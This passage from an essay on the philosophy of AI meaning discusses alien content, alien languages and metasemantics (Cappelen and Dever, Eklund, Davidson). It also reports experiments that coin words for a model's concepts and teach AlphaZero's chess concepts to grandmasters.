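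This describes how people talk, but it can make reasonable-looking arguments fail. Consider the argument "Whatever Ana said is true; the chatbot said the same as Ana; so what the chatbot said is true." If the second premise uses the visitor's standard, both premises can be true and the conclusion false, since the lift may be broken without anyone cleaning it. To avoid this, we have to choose a standard on which contents that count as the same never differ in truth, and use it throughout the argument.

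Even a fixed standard for when contents count as the same may not ensure that content is preserved as it is passed on. Suppose that, for meeting a tour group, two starting times count as the same if they are no more than five minutes apart. Ana writes 9:00 in a notice, the chatbot reads it and prints 9:05, and Luis then tells a friend 9:10. Each time counts as the same as the one before it, but the friend's time is ten minutes later than Ana's and so counts as different.

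If we sort times into fixed groups, for instance by rounding to the nearest ten minutes, sameness becomes transitive, as logic requires. But 9:04 and 9:06 then count as different, because they round to 9:00 and 9:10, while 9:06 and 9:14 count as the same. Any fixed grouping of contents that vary continuously will put some nearly identical contents in different groups.

Relying on similar rather than identical content is riskier in testimony, because the speaker often doesn't know the hearer's purpose. If Luis forms a belief that is only similar to what a chatbot printed, the chatbot's reliability doesn't automatically extend to his belief. He may then pass it on to someone who cares about the detail that has changed. People accept this risk when they summarise or translate, and they usually manage because they can ask further questions. They can question a chatbot too, but if its concepts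 differ from theirs in ways nobody has noticed, they may not know what to ask.

How much a difference in word use matters depends on the sentence. Suppose that Ana uses "Paris" only for the area within the city's official limits, while the model also uses it for the suburbs. They will disagree about whether the Grande Arche, a monument just outside the limits, is in Paris, and they may not realise that the disagreement is about the word. Both will say, correctly, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. On the worlds view they still express different propositions, because the model's would have been true even if Eiffel had built his tower in the suburbs, while Ana's would not. Even so, Luis can rely on either of them to find the tower.

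## Contents that humans may be unable to express

If Ana learns that the model also uses "Paris" for the suburbs, she can explain the difference to Luis in a sentence, but a model might also represent something that no English sentence could explain to him. Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, call this "alien content". They imagine a community in which people have started to die younger and nobody can work out why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, court rulings and much else, and finds a common factor. It identifies some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure as instances of the factor. The factor may be a known disease, or a new one that only needs a name. It may also cut across "disease", "violence" and our other categories, in which case we would struggle to say even what sort of thing to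 look for.

### Odd words and alien structure

A word for this factor would resemble "grue", a predicate invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is grue if it is green and observed before a certain future date, or blue and not observed before then. In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund calls a language alien only if it differs from ours in structure. He doesn't count words like "grue" as alien, however hard they are to learn, because "Emeralds are grue" has the same structure as "Emeralds are green". Cappelen and Dever also treat an odd predicate as a comparatively easy case. We at least know what kind of content it has, and we might learn it from examples or find something close to it among our own categories.

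A very strange grammar can still be familiar in Eklund's sense. In *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas (IAI), he mentions a language from a Jorge Luis Borges story in which "The moon rose above the river" becomes roughly "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned". The central words are verbs, which our languages also have. Mahant (2025), in *Alien Structure*, a review of Eklund's book of the same name, similarly distinguishes the alien from the merely unfamiliar, which we can come to know well by examining and using it.

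For Eklund, one way a language could be alien is for its sentences to consist of expressions from unfamiliar logical categories, with nothing that works like a name or a predicate. Cappelen and Dever describe an AI system that draws maps and is free to redesign its methods. It might adopt an unfamiliar geometry and show distances, times and political ties in a single layout, until nobody could recognise the result as a map.

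The other way is to have no truth conditions. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the outputs of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, might express only constraints on probabilities. To invent an example, a signal might be only an instruction to treat rain as twice as likely as snow. Like advice, it would be neither true nor false. Eklund points out that lacking truth conditions need not be very strange, since some philosophers already hold that moral sentences express attitudes and describe nothing. He would find it more alien for something to describe the world much as our declarative sentences do and still lack truth conditions.

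Some well-known claims seem to rule out languages without predication and languages without truth conditions. Davidson wrote that we can't understand how any sentence works without understanding predication, and Lewis wrote that a semantics without truth conditions is not a semantics. Eklund replies that these claims rest on the languages we already know. He believes alien languages are possible because he sees no reason why they wouldn't be and rejects the arguments against them. This is a reasonable starting point, but it provides no example, and he accepts that every proposed example may be open to challenge.

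### Two puzzles about strange systems

The philosopher Agustín Rayo has described a language whose symbols all belong to one category and whose strings correspond to sets of possible worlds. Eklund compares the strings' structure to that of coordinates. As a much simplified, invented example, suppose there are only eight possible worlds, arranged in a row. "L" picks out the left half of the row and "R" the right half, and each further letter picks out the left or right half of what remains, so "LR" picks out the third and fourth worlds. If the Eiffel Tower is in Paris in exactly the first four worlds, "L" is true in the same worlds as Ana's sentence. On the worlds view, it expresses the same proposition, although no part of it refers to the tower or to Paris.

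Eklund's first puzzle is about what makes such strings representations. Pairing them with sets of possible worlds isn't enough, because we could do the same with the pebbles on a beach and the pebbles still wouldn't represent anything.

His second puzzle is what makes a system alien rather than just odd on the surface. "Mortal senile wise" doesn't look like an English sentence, but a community could have a convention that a row of predicates means that something has all those properties. The string would then mean that something is mortal, senile and wise, so the language would look alien even though its contents were ordinary.

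Eklund lists three possible responses to the puzzles:

- A "superficialist" says that matching strings with sets of worlds is enough for representation, and that looking different enough is enough for being alien.
- Someone who starts from metaphysics first asks what propositions are. If every simple proposition consists of objects and a property or relation, as Russell thought, then no language expresses alien ones.
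- Someone who starts from cognition asks how a thinker would use the strings. If she can use "L" only by thinking that the tower is in Paris, the language is alien only on the surface. If she can think in such strings directly, it is alien all the way down.

Eklund is unsure how attractive he finds the last approach. It has one practical advantage for language models, because researchers can examine and alter the states a network uses, whereas inspecting its output would not settle the matter.

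### Familiar sentences with a hidden structure

The cognitive approach also suggests the reverse of the "mortal senile wise" case. A model might print "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" even though the sentence, as the model uses it, has only the kind of structure that "LR" has.

Eklund reaches this possibility through an argument by Gabe Dupre, who agrees with Noam Chomsky that people acquire language through inborn structures specific to language. Deep learning systems use general learning methods to reproduce what people say and write, so Dupre thinks they are unlikely to process language as people do. Eklund suggests that if Dupre is right, a model's sentences might have a different linguistic structure from ours, or none.

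Eklund himself doubts this. The suggestion relies on the cognitive approach, which he considers shaky, and models' sentences do follow rules that we can explain by sorting words into different kinds. He also sees no reason why a general learner could not learn English with exactly the structure it has. Feng and Steinhardt's evidence that a model represents who lives where supports his doubts, because such a model has something much more like names and predicates than like "LR". If the printed sentence inherits its meaning from English, it may inherit its structure as well, whatever happens inside the network. But Eklund thinks there would be no reason to expect a language that AI systems developed for themselves to have the structure of human languages.

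### When something else fixes the content

A related proposal is that an AI system might have an alien metasemantics, meaning that its words get their content from facts that play no part in human language. Kripke's chains of use may fix what names refer to in English, but Cappelen and Dever think this is a contingent fact about English speakers. Our names would work differently if we ignored their history and cared only about the descriptions people associate with them. What GPT-3 means by "snow is white" might depend on how Common Crawl, the web archive that supplied much of its training text, extracts and stores pages. An alien metasemantics could still produce familiar contents, so the model's "Paris" could refer to Paris, but for a different reason than a person's does.

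Not everything can fix content. Cappelen and Dever imagine someone who claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing, because the position of quartz crystals determines meaning for rocks. They reply that a society without money could have a recession, since a slump in barter would slow its economy, but a widespread need for haircuts would not be a recession. Similarly, whatever fixes content must explain why a thing has the truth conditions it has, and the position of quartz crystals doesn't.

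This test doesn't work if the contents lack truth conditions. In that case, Cappelen and Dever propose going up a level and asking why certain facts fix content. Chains of use may fix the reference of names because we use names to pass on information about distant things, and an AI system's states may serve a comparable purpose. If humans and the system have nothing in common at that level either, we can go up another level and ask again. Cappelen and Dever accept that this hierarchy of theories has no end.

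Eklund objects that each level is supposed to explain what determines the facts at the level below, so an endless hierarchy of theories would require an endless chain of dependence, which many philosophers think is impossible. He prefers a single general theory of what fixes meaning in any language, with the theories for English and for AI systems as special cases. The general theory would cover more cases without making the special theories true, just as a general truth about triangles doesn't make the corresponding truth about equilateral triangles true. Cappelen and Dever suspect that the choice between one general theory and several specific ones largely depends on where we draw boundaries. But that reply makes the endless hierarchy look optional, since Eklund's theory covers the same cases without it. Eklund also remarks that we don't need AI to show that theories based on human history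 are too narrow, because the Swampman thought experiment already shows this.

### Davidson against untranslatable languages

In his 1974 essay *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson attacked the idea that other thinkers might describe the world truly in concepts so different from ours that we could not translate them. His central argument is roughly this:

1. If such thinkers had a language, many of its sentences would be true but untranslatable into ours.
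2. We understand what it is for sentences of another language to be true through statements such as "'La tour Eiffel est à Paris' is true in French if and only if the Eiffel Tower is in Paris."
3. Each statement of this kind translates the foreign sentence.
4. So we have no grasp of what it would be for a language to be largely true but untranslatable.

Davidson considered whether intermediaries could help us recognize a language we can't translate. Perhaps we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian ourselves. He asked how we could then tell that the Saturnians were translating. He also considered languages that we can translate only in part. He thought we must assume a good deal of agreement before we can interpret anyone. Where we still differ, we may be unable to tell whether we differ in concepts or in beliefs.

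Cappelen and Dever give two replies. First, we might recognise that a system sorts objects intelligently even though none of our categories sorts them the same way. Davidson could accept this, since a few untranslatable predicates in an otherwise intelligible language are not the total failure of translation he attacked. Second, Davidson's method of interpretation needs a subject with beliefs and desires, and an AI system may have contents without having either. Davidson would presumably conclude that such a system has no language, but that conclusion depends on his view that there is no content without belief, which anyone who accepts inherited reference has already given up. Cappelen and Dever add that we could still try to interpret the system through our own desires, because we build such systems to serve those desires.

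Eklund denies that the 1974 argument shows every language must have predication. One can also question the second step, because children learn a first language without translating it into another. English speakers might therefore be able to learn a language that can't be translated into English.

### Borrowing the alien's word

We can also add words to English. Cappelen and Dever imagine introducing "gloobish" for whatever feature makes a certain AI system's red light flash. If the word just means "has the feature that the system picks out", it is easy to introduce but we learn little from it, just as we learn nothing about the *Iliad* by stipulating that "iliadic" means whatever the poem's first line means in Greek. It would be better for "gloobish" to mean the feature itself. Putnam's word "elm" meant elms because he deferred to botanists, but it is unclear whether we can defer to an AI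 system in the same way, partly because doing so may require us to regard it as knowing more than we do.

Eklund thinks that borrowed words are inadequate when the other language's structure is alien to ours. We could use "F" for whatever angels represent with one of their words, but we would not represent it in the way they do. Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, replies that we could also stipulate that "F" has the same logical form as the angels' word, or preserves whatever matters about that form. On this view, human languages can represent anything that any language can, but we might lack direct understanding. We could know that a remark means X without being able to think X on hearing it. Richardson admits that the stipulation may be impossible in practice. It is also hard to see what a speaker achieves by giving her word a form that she can't use in thought. If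 she achieves nothing, Eklund and Richardson disagree more about what to call "representing" than about what people can do.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for models' concepts and tried this with Gemma, a small Google model. They added a word to its vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent that word. To capture Gemma's own concept of a good answer, they had it write several answers to each request and score them, then trained the new word, written here as "good-M", on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers.

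Gemma wrote an effusive recipe when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely good-M". When asked for one that was "extremely not good-M", it refused to give a recipe, although it had not been trained on "not" with the new word. Over 50 samples of each kind of answer, Gemma gave the "extremely good-M" answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5 and the "extremely not good-M" answers 3.2. The new word therefore combines with ordinary English at least to some extent, but the difference in scores is modest.

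We can say roughly in English that the predicate "good-M" picks out answers that Gemma would score highly. Hewitt and colleagues concede that existing words may be enough to describe any concept at length. They want new words because long descriptions are cumbersome, as it would be to describe a house each time instead of using the word "house", and because researchers who use a familiar label such as "good" are more likely to assume that the model's concept matches theirs. These reasons are sensible, but they don't require any content to be inexpressible.

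### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Chess is a better test of whether people can learn a concept that a machine reached first. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without seeing human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that many human chess concepts nevertheless emerged in its network (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people lacked (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

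They compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred in a position with a worse sequence it had considered. They then searched for a direction v in the activations, using as few units as possible, that favoured the better sequence at every step t:

v · (activations in the better sequence at t) ≥ v · (activations in the worse sequence at t)

To be useful, a concept also had to be teachable. Schut and colleagues trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified the concept and tested it on new ones. This student improved faster than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts by requiring that the student not already know them. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games could account for them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games could.

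Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

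Together they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster put his bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated to the same square. The pawn move exposed Black's king, which made a later queen sacrifice work. One grandmaster described an idea from another puzzle for the same concept as useful but "not natural".

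Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept. Each round had only four puzzles per concept, so much of a grandmaster's improvement could come from a slightly easier second set. The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for counterintuitive moves. The researchers had trained the student network on random positions to check for general improvement, but no grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero moves for comparison. The results are fair evidence that the players learned something from AlphaZero, but weaker evidence that they learned these particular concepts.

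Hewitt and colleagues call the concepts "alien, but learnable". The concepts are not alien in Eklund's sense, because each is a feature that some plans have and others lack, which makes it the content of a predicate. We can also describe each example in ordinary chess terms, though Schut and colleagues find it hard to say what the examples of one concept have in common. Their study could not have found a concept beyond human understanding, because they searched only for single directions in the activations and kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples.
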